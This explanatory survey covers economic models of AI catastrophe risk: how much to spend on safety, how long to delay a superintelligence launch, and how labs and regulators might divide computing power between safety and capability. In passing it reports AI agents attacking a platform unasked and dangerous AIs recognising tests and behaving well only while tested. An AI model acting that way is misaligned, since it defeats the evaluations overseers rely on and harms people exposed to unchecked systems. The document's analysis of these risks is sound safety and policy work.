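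The value of life in this calculation is also disputable. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. At that value, the $100 billion would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. Chevalier suggests that people may not see extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or may misjudge small probabilities. If they misjudge them, the low spending was a mistake and should not guide future spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already calls for much more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

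Jones handles the uncertainty by drawing the inputs at random 10 million times. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent and is zero in a third of the draws. These results have the same problem with units. They also average the best choices of planners who each know the true productivity, while a real planner has to choose one budget before knowing it. The draws also give only about a 10 percent chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable risk. Someone unsure of even the order of magnitude should give low productivity much more weight.

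Setting a cap on spending requires less information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's result from information security to the control of AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Jones's curve has the same limit, since ln(a)/a is never above 37 percent. For a 1 percent risk of death, with a life valued at $10 million, the cap is $37,000 per person in total, less than half of what Jones's baseline would cost. The cap can rule out budgets that are too large, but it can't establish that any spending is worthwhile.

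Lashkari raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probabilities instead of the average ones. This favours spending if the planner is unsure only about the size of the risk. If the planner is also unsure how productive the spending is, the worst case may be that it has no effect, and a planner following this rule would then spend nothing.

It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect the development of AI itself, and Jones lists slowing down among the possible strategies. Part of the cost of safety is then the growth society gives up while it waits, and the return depends on how much safer AI becomes during the wait.

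## How long to delay deployment while safety improves

Researchers use launch-timing models to work out how long developers should hold back an AI they could already deploy. Each year of waiting lowers the risk that the launch ends in catastrophe. But people keep dying of other causes in the meantime, and a war or pandemic could destroy civilisation before the launch.

### The launch rule

Binder published perhaps the simplest of these models in 2021. Humanity can launch a superintelligent AI whenever it likes. If the AI is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Let m be the background hazard while people wait, and r(t) the risk of catastrophe from a launch at time t. Then

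chance of success = e^(−mt) × (1 − r(t)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first at a proportional rate of m, so waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the second rises at a faster proportional rate.

Suppose that safety research makes the launch risk shrink at a constant rate k from its initial level r₀, so that r(t) = r₀ × e^(−kt). The chance of a good launch then rises at a proportional rate of k × r / (1 − r). Setting this equal to m gives the rule:

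launch when r = m / (m + k).

If the risk is already below the accepted level r, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise the wait is ln(r₀ / r) / k. The table starts from an illustrative risk of 50 percent.

| Background hazard a year (m) | Safety progress a year (k) | Risk accepted at launch | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 50% | None | 50% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 33% | 8 years | 54% |
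| 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 65 years | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 11 years | 99% |

A background hazard of 2.5 percent a year corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, so it suits someone who counts the deaths of people alive today. A hazard of 0.1 percent, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today's total danger, suits someone who counts only extinction. Even if the two agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer, at a k of 5 percent the first launches after 8 years at a 33 percent risk, while the second waits 65 years for the risk to fall to 2 percent.

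The chance of a good launch can't exceed 100 percent, so there is a limit to how long it is worth waiting, however safety research goes. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the limit is about 28 years when m is 2.5 percent and about 690 years when m is 0.1 percent. Waiting forever makes catastrophe certain, as permanent stagnation does in the growth models, so humanity should launch eventually, no matter how dangerous the AI is.

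If AI systems already in use are dangerous, m should include that danger too. Gan counts it when comparing early and late pauses.

### A model for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the same decision from a "person-affecting" stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

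He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97 percent.

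If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. In reply to a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on this basis. The calculation shows only the levels of risk at which life expectancy would rise.

When waiting is possible, his assumptions change Binder's rule slightly, and the accepted risk becomes (m − m₁) / (m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and 3.9 years if it removes half. If it removes only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 5 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly, and even then for well under a year.

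One of the published waiting times is wrong. For a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. A commenter who rebuilt the model also got 31.4.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls the 1,400-year figure a serious error. Bostrom conceded that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. The exact figure has little effect on timing as long as the gain in lifespan is large. Even an unlimited lifespan would only shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. If AI added just 20 years of life, the wait would be about 19 years and the accepted risk about 6 percent.

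The assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year matters more. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but far fewer of them would die in the first years of a delay than the model assumes. Suppose deaths start at 0.75 percent a year and rise steadily, so that people still have 40 years left on average. At a k of 5 percent and a starting risk of 50 percent, Binder's rule then gives a wait of about 14 years instead of 8, and the accepted risk falls from 33 to about 25 percent. Even someone who counts only existing people should therefore wait longer than the simple model implies.

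### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three features to the model. The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each row also includes the features from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| A discount rate of 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
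| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting reduces the value of a very long life relative to the years people can expect anyway. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. At that rate, the limit in the choice between deploying now and never deploying falls from 97 to 44 percent. The higher figure depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year.

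If life after launch is also twice as good, that limit rises to 72 percent. Further improvements in quality have less and less effect. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, even an unlimited improvement in quality would shorten the wait only from 6.7 to 3.6 years, because the wait would then depend mainly on the chance of living to see a successful launch.

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. At 10 percent safety progress, it does so once life after launch is about 1.23 times as good as life now.

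Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, this lowers the accepted risk from about 25 to 21 percent.

All these features matter most when safety improves slowly. When safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is between three and four years in every version, so people with quite different values could agree on a date.

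### Launching on test results

The models so far assume that the decision-maker knows the launch risk. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker is uncertain and starts by treating 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent as equally likely values for the risk when AGI first becomes available. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail, so each result changes the probabilities of the seven values. The decision-maker launches when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a date chosen in advance.

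In one scenario, AGI is available now and safety progress is fast at first but soon slows down. The expected wait under the best policy is 1.4 years if the true initial risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Averaged over all seven values of the initial risk, tests lengthen the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety progress stays somewhat faster in the middle years, tests instead shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Tests improve the outcome in both cases, so a higher average risk at launch does not by itself show that testing failed.

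The gains are small, between 0.06 and 3.6 percent of expected value across eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

A test result is also weaker evidence if a dangerous AI can recognise tests and behave well during them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström points to growing evidence that current systems are beginning to have the awareness needed to do this. Bostrom's model does not include such an AI, and a decision-maker who trusted the model's tests too much could launch too early.

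Bostrom also models a case where safety research speeds up once AGI exists, which favours moving quickly until then and pausing just before full deployment. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in *Import AI 445* (2026) that critics might compare this strategy to catching a falling knife, because a pause that comes slightly too late is useless.

### Whose lives count

Most critics objected to the exclusion of future generations. Häggström found it uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the huge number of people who might live in the future helped found longtermism. Zvi repeated an argument that giving no weight to future people leads to absurd conclusions, such as accepting worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone alive.

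Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He writes that he had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left that out because the paper was getting too long, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Häggström replies in effect that such disclaimers aren't enough, because authors are responsible for which question they publish first, and policymakers may take the results literally.

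The short delays depend heavily on this exclusion. A commenter tested this by assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait for existing people alone is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait about 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The same sacrifice added at least four years to every delay in Bostrom's basic table.

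Existing people may also want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two roughly cancel out. His answer does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he agrees belongs in the analysis he set aside.

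People disagree about how strong that wish is. Zvi cites a poll in which most respondents would accept a risk of less than 1 percent. With a k of 10 percent and a background hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule gives an accepted risk of 1 percent, so these respondents chose roughly as if only extinction counted. As evidence that the wish is weak, a commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Bostrom thinks governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia.

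Häggström argues that, whatever the calculation shows, nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. None of the timing models includes consent. Even existing people have conflicting interests. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a k of 5 percent, someone with 10 years left does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left does best to wait about 14 years. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

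Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 80 years, m would halve and, with k unchanged, the wait would rise from 8 to 18 years. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, or even the expectation of one soon, could justify a delay of decades. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it could change the answer more than most of the factors he models.

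The recommended launch date stays the same as time passes, because the rule depends on the remaining risk, which will be lower next year. This answers a commenter's objection that if the recommended delay is three years today, it will be three years again next year, and so on forever. Indefinite delay is possible for a different reason, which Bostrom raises in a footnote. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, their successors may make the same choice when the date arrives.

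### What faster safety work does to the wait

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In the first table, with m at 2.5 percent, raising k from 1 to 5 percent changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 8 years, because waiting now reduces risk enough to justify the delay. Raising k from 10 to 50 percent cuts the wait from 9 years to under 5, because the safety work is done sooner. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest when k is about 3.3 times m. That is 8.3 percent a year for someone who counts all deaths, but only 0.33 percent for someone who counts only extinction. For someone who counts only extinction, almost any realistic speedup in safety research therefore shortens the best delay.

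A single discovery has a different effect from a faster pace. Suppose m is 2.5 percent, k is 10 percent and the starting risk is 50 percent.

| Change | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 20% | 64% |
| A discovery halves today's risk | 2.2 years | 20% | 76% |
| Safety progress doubles to 20% a year | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |

The discovery doesn't lower the risk at launch, because the accepted risk depends only on m and k. The planner uses the whole improvement to launch seven years sooner. This greatly benefits people who would otherwise have died during those years, but it does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Doubling the pace of safety research helps existing people about as much as the discovery does, and it also nearly halves the risk at launch.

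If the launch date were fixed, the discovery would halve the risk at launch. A funder who wants to prevent extinction therefore needs to know whether developers would launch sooner if AI were safer.

Binder used the same rule to argue that publishing a safety technique might increase the danger to humanity. A government that fears destruction in a war has a higher m than humanity as a whole, so it will accept more risk, and the technique could make a launch attractive to it while the risk is still too high for everyone else. Without the technique, however, the government in the basic model would still launch once the risk had fallen to the level it accepts, so publication brings the launch forward without making it riskier. Binder's argument therefore requires a further assumption, for example that other countries would have used the extra years to negotiate a ban.

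## Dividing a laboratory's computing power between safety and capability

Launch-timing models take the pace of safety progress as given. A laboratory can speed up that progress by moving computing power into safety research, but this leaves less for serving customers or building stronger models. Several 2026 proposals would regulate this division, and Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled their possible effects.

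### The proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers should slow capability progress so that safety work can keep up. He pointed out that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in slowing down, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

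The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four ways for a government to slow its own companies.

| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
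| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself |

The publication rule exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Under the rule, a company that used its safety share to advance capability would have to reveal the results to its competitors.

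In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He preferred a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

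### Gan's model

Gan's model covers development from automated software engineering (capability F = 0) to top-expert performance (F = 1). A laboratory divides its computing power, K, into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, which add up to 1. Capability then advances at

speed at which F rises = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

φ(F) measures how good AI of capability F is at AI research, and ε measures how strongly research speed responds to computing power. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so halving the research share cuts the speed by 29 percent. Over 18 months at full speed, computing power grows eightfold and the AI becomes ten times as good at research, so capability rises 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

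A laboratory that halves its research share from the beginning finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. If computing power didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at

speed at which S rises = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)] per month.

Safety knowledge S multiplies both state risk and step risk by e^(−S). At the usual safety share of 5 percent, a month of research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because researchers learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

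The baseline combines the AI Futures Project's judgments with Gan's own assumptions.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Probability under a risk ceiling | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up |
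| Usual shares | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Illustrative |
| Response of research speed to computing power (ε) | 0.5 | Assumed |

The AI Futures Project offered its figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan's results therefore show what follows if those figures are right.

The 40 percent figure matters most because Gan derives the productivity of safety research from it. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to research done during a year's pause, but the AI Futures Project expects a risk ceiling to help in other ways, such as making companies choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw models that misbehave. If research accounted for only half of the proportional fall in the hazard, the fitted productivity would be about half as high.

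### Who should give up computing power for safety

A laboratory can take extra computing power for safety from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when each capability level arrives. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level, but the laboratory also spends longer at each level, which adds state risk, and reaches its best model later.

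Gan compares the two by measuring the services that customers lose. A month's services are worth the square root of computing power times model quality, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during development, or about two months' worth.

With that budget, customers can fund a safety share of 14.8 percent throughout development, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Spending the same budget earlier lowers the probability further, to 52.1 percent if safety gets 25.8 percent of computing power for roughly the first year and 5 percent afterwards. The best schedule Gan found has twelve stages, starts with more than a third of computing power in safety, and lowers the probability to 51 percent.

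Early safety work protects against more of the danger. It also takes less value from customers, because their share of computing power is worth less to them before computing power has grown and models have improved. Shifting safety work later relative to customer services could be better only if safety productivity rose more than threefold during development.

In the growth models, by contrast, society spends more on safety as it grows richer. Gan's result differs partly because the danger ends when development ends and because learning depends on the share of computing power that safety receives, not on the amount. If safety research also became faster as computing power grew, the case for doing it early would be weaker.

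Capability research is sometimes the cheaper source. The next table starts from a safety share of 14.8 percent and adds one more percentage point.

| Source of the extra percentage point | Cumulative hazard removed | Customer services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use everything it frees at the end | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
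| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking the point from capability research rather than from customers removes 25 percent more hazard but delays the end of development by about three days. The harm from that delay depends on how much computing power customers can use once development is complete, when the laboratory in the model no longer needs capability research. If customers can use the computing power this frees, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones that increase. If they can't, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose little from the delay. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of computing power after completion. Below that level, capability research is the better source.

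Several assumptions move this threshold.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research usually gets 35% of computing power | 46.6% |
| Capability research usually gets 65% | 97.4% |
| Research speed responds less to computing power (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to computing power (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power | 116% |
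| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 240% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (power of 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose three times as much | 106.5% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Development takes 36 months | 60.9% |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% | 63.5% |

If the threshold is above about 95 percent, the largest share customers could receive, taking computing power from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers. The last row is useful because people who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on whether capability research or customers should give up computing power.

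The evidence Gan cites suggests that capability research should contribute more than it does in the baseline. In Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, research has more than the 64 percent share at which it becomes the cheaper source in every case, although the accounts count free users and internal use as research. Estimates of how customers respond to the price of AI services also imply that extra services lose value much faster than they would under the square root. Those estimates cover the short run, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

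At the baseline budget, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 percentage point compared with the best schedule that takes computing power only from customers. With a budget six times as large, the difference is 9 to 16 points, because little computing power is left to take from customers.

### When a regulator can promise both low risk and limited delay

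A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. As explained in the discussion of deadlines, Gan's ceiling requires safety research to halve the final model's state risk nearly six times within 30 months. This is impossible if the productivity of safety research is below 57% of the fitted value.

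Gan has the laboratory do its safety research first, to find a policy that also leaves computing power for developing the AI. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety and does not advance capability. It then follows the usual development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of it on the original schedule takes only an eighth, and safety research gets the rest.

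Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This requirement is higher than 0.57 partly because the laboratory needs some computing power for capability, but mostly because the lower figure excludes step risk. At the usual pace, step risk doubles the final model's hazard, so the laboratory must halve the hazard once more to offset it. The policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe at 0.69 of the fitted productivity and 2 percent at the full fitted value.

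This leaves customers with no services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of services, but the percentage is that low only because computing power keeps doubling, reaching about a thousand times its initial level after five years. Measured over the first two years, the loss is 100 percent.

The policy also depends on computing power growing on schedule, and a laboratory with no customers might struggle to pay for that. By Gan's formulas, if growth stopped during the first year and then resumed, the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. If growth never resumed, the laboratory couldn't follow the usual path, which eventually requires four times the initial computing power. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that it buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the equipment. Such commitments may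 make a sudden stop unlikely, but the laboratory would still have to go 30 months without revenue.

A regulator that knows more about productivity can choose a less strict policy. If it can rule out productivity below the fitted value, the laboratory needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research. The laboratory can then give 39 percent of its computing power to customers, 40 percent to safety and 21 percent to capability. Under this policy, customers lose about 4 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the stricter policy, because the laboratory does only as much safety research as the ceiling requires.

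The result depends heavily on whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it becomes useless as capability rises, doing the research first requires higher productivity than the fitted value. Gan's ceiling, about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, matters less. Lowering it to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example raises the minimum productivity only from 0.57 to about 0.64.

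The full-speed probability of catastrophe does not affect these requirements, but only because of how Gan sets the ceiling. Gan chooses the ceiling so that a laboratory with the fitted productivity uses exactly the 12 months available if it slows down just enough to comply. A lower probability of catastrophe therefore lowers the ceiling proportionally. If AI were less dangerous but the regulator kept the same ceiling, the promises would be easier to keep.

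A laboratory that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than if it went at full speed. The policies above carry far less risk because their hazard is well below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator concerned with total risk could limit the cumulative hazard instead.

### Fixed shares or a risk ceiling

If a regulator fixes the shares of computing power, it knows roughly when each level of capability will arrive, but not how dangerous it will be. A risk ceiling limits the danger but makes the timing uncertain, because the delay grows if safety research turns out to be unproductive. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 25 months at half the fitted productivity. At a quarter, the delay is 52 months, and a rival would overtake the laboratory long before it ended.

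Gan compares the proposals under ten assumptions about how safety research works. For each assumption, Gan adjusts every rule to fit and holds the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
| 12-month pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
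| Older models for research | 36 points lower to 12 points higher |
| Risk ceiling | 74 points lower to 24 points higher |

Minimum shares and the pause lower the risk in every case, because they move computing power into safety research early. The other two rules delay development mostly in its late stages, when operating the existing AI is already dangerous. If the extra time produces little safety knowledge, these two rules mainly add state risk.

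If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and using older models raises it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then spends less time at the more dangerous levels.

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5 percent of computing power for capability research. By Gan's equation, this would delay the end of development by about 15 months, three more than the regulator can allow, so Gan leaves 7.7 percent instead. Gan also lengthens the lag in the rule on older models from nine months to 21.

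In August, the AI Futures Project took the opposite view of timing, objecting that fixed shares gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak. It argued that time is most valuable later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. The disagreement is about how fast safety research improves as AI does. In Gan's baseline, a month of research is equally productive throughout. Late delays do better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after development ends. Amodei's claim that researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023 is some evidence that productivity rises, but nobody has measured the increase.

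By November, writers at the AI Futures Project had come to oppose relying on risk assessments for a different reason. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models anyway. Westover also compared waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. These arguments pose a serious problem for the risk ceiling in Gan's model, which assumes that the regulator can observe the hazard exactly.

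The organisation's newer plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit capability research to 15 percent of computing power and have independent auditors verify how companies use that power. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more lasting policy. Cutting the capability share from 50 to 15 percent gains about seven months under Gan's equation, though the two estimates start from different dates and shares.

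### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Gan's regulator must choose a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead study a regulator that can keep adjusting its policy as evidence arrives. A firm in their model decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information, but increases in scale are irreversible. The regulator may know much less than the firm, and it doesn't know how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

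Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive limit on how far a firm may scale up a technology. The limit at each date is the scale the regulator would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. For example, the regulator might set the limit at 10 this year and raise it to 20 next year if tests go well, but keep it at 10 if they go badly. It doesn't tax anything below the limit.

They prove that no policy has a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself, and the limit keeps the firm from going beyond that path. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower. The model assumes that the firm gains disproportionately from success or suffers less than society from harm, so if slowing down benefits the firm, it benefits society too. Of the policies with this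 worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a firm is unlikely to plan around a limit it expects the regulator to abandon.

The proof supports the general idea of a limit that changes with the evidence, but a regulator can't use it to work out what the limit should be. The model has no rival, so waiting only delays the technology's benefits. If a rival were a year behind, the regulator might have to raise the limit before the evidence justified it. The firm also doesn't choose how much to spend on safety research, which is the central decision in Gan's model.

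Under the AI Futures Project's August plan, the government would adjust the minimum shares as it measured how capable AI was becoming, which is a rough version of an adaptive limit. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, however, the limit changes with evidence about whether the technology is harmful. A regulator that measured only capability would learn how fast AI is advancing, but not whether safety research is keeping up.

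## Safety research that depends on capable systems, and the rebound after a pause

In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage of development, which is a large part of the case for pausing early. If researchers learn more from stronger AI, an early pause improves safety less and a late pause improves it more. Anyone planning a pause also has to allow for an overhang, the computing power and ideas that build up during the pause and speed up progress afterwards.

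### How rising productivity changes the best time to pause

Gan measures the benefit of a short pause as the cumulative hazard it removes per month:

m × A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge researchers gain in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state risk of keeping the existing AI in use for another month. As development proceeds, A falls and w rises, so a constant m favours the earliest possible pause.

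The table applies this formula to Gan's 18-month scenario with three productivity curves. All three produce the same total safety knowledge at full speed, so they differ only in when researchers gain it. The figures for rising productivity are worked examples, not Gan's own results.

| Productivity of safety research during development | Pause at the start | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
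| Constant | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.039 | −0.126 |
| Triples | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.062 | −0.088 |
| Rises tenfold | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.079 | −0.034 |

If productivity stays constant, each month of pause at the start is worth three times as much as a month of pause at month 15. If productivity rises tenfold, each month of the later pause is worth about 50 percent more than a month of the earlier one.

The value of a late pause depends as much on containing the existing AI as on research. At month 17, pausing adds risk in every row because the existing AI carries a state risk of about 0.18 a month, assuming the laboratory keeps using it. If the laboratory could lock the AI away and reduce the state risk to almost nothing, the same pause would reduce risk by 0.057 a month with constant productivity and by 0.148 with the tenfold rise.

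The best time for a long pause depends less on the curve. Gan finds that a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety still works best at the start, even if productivity triples. A year of such research at the start removes almost 90 percent of the later hazard, so more productive research could remove little more.

### The case for speeding up and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a model in which safety progress speeds up sharply once AGI exists. Before then, researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with. Once AGI exists, but before anyone deploys it widely, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it as a research assistant. Safety progress slows again after they have solved the easiest problems.

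| Period | Length | Share of the remaining risk removed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Immediately afterwards | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| From then on | Unlimited | 2% |

These rates are illustrative. The burst removes 48 percent of the risk in 1.3 years. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

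Suppose AGI arrives in five years and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The best pause after its arrival is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 5 years if it is 95 percent. Many of the best pauses in the model last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because progress slows at those points.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward. In the same case, if the risk today is 20 or 50 percent, it is best to build AGI at once instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk is 80 percent or more, speeding up is not worthwhile. If AGI would otherwise take 10 or 20 years, some speeding up is best at every level of risk in the model.

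This result depends on wanting an early launch. Speeding up makes a launch in 1.3 years possible, but it doesn't make a launch in 6.3 years any safer, because the burst and five years of ordinary work leave the same risk in either order. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 26 percent by the early launch and 20 percent by the later one. Bostrom's decision-maker, who counts only people alive today, accepts the extra 6 percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner, while someone who counted only extinction would wait.

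At higher levels of risk, even Bostrom's decision-maker wants to wait more than 6.3 years. Building AGI early would then replace work that removes 5 percent of the risk a year with work that removes only 2 percent.

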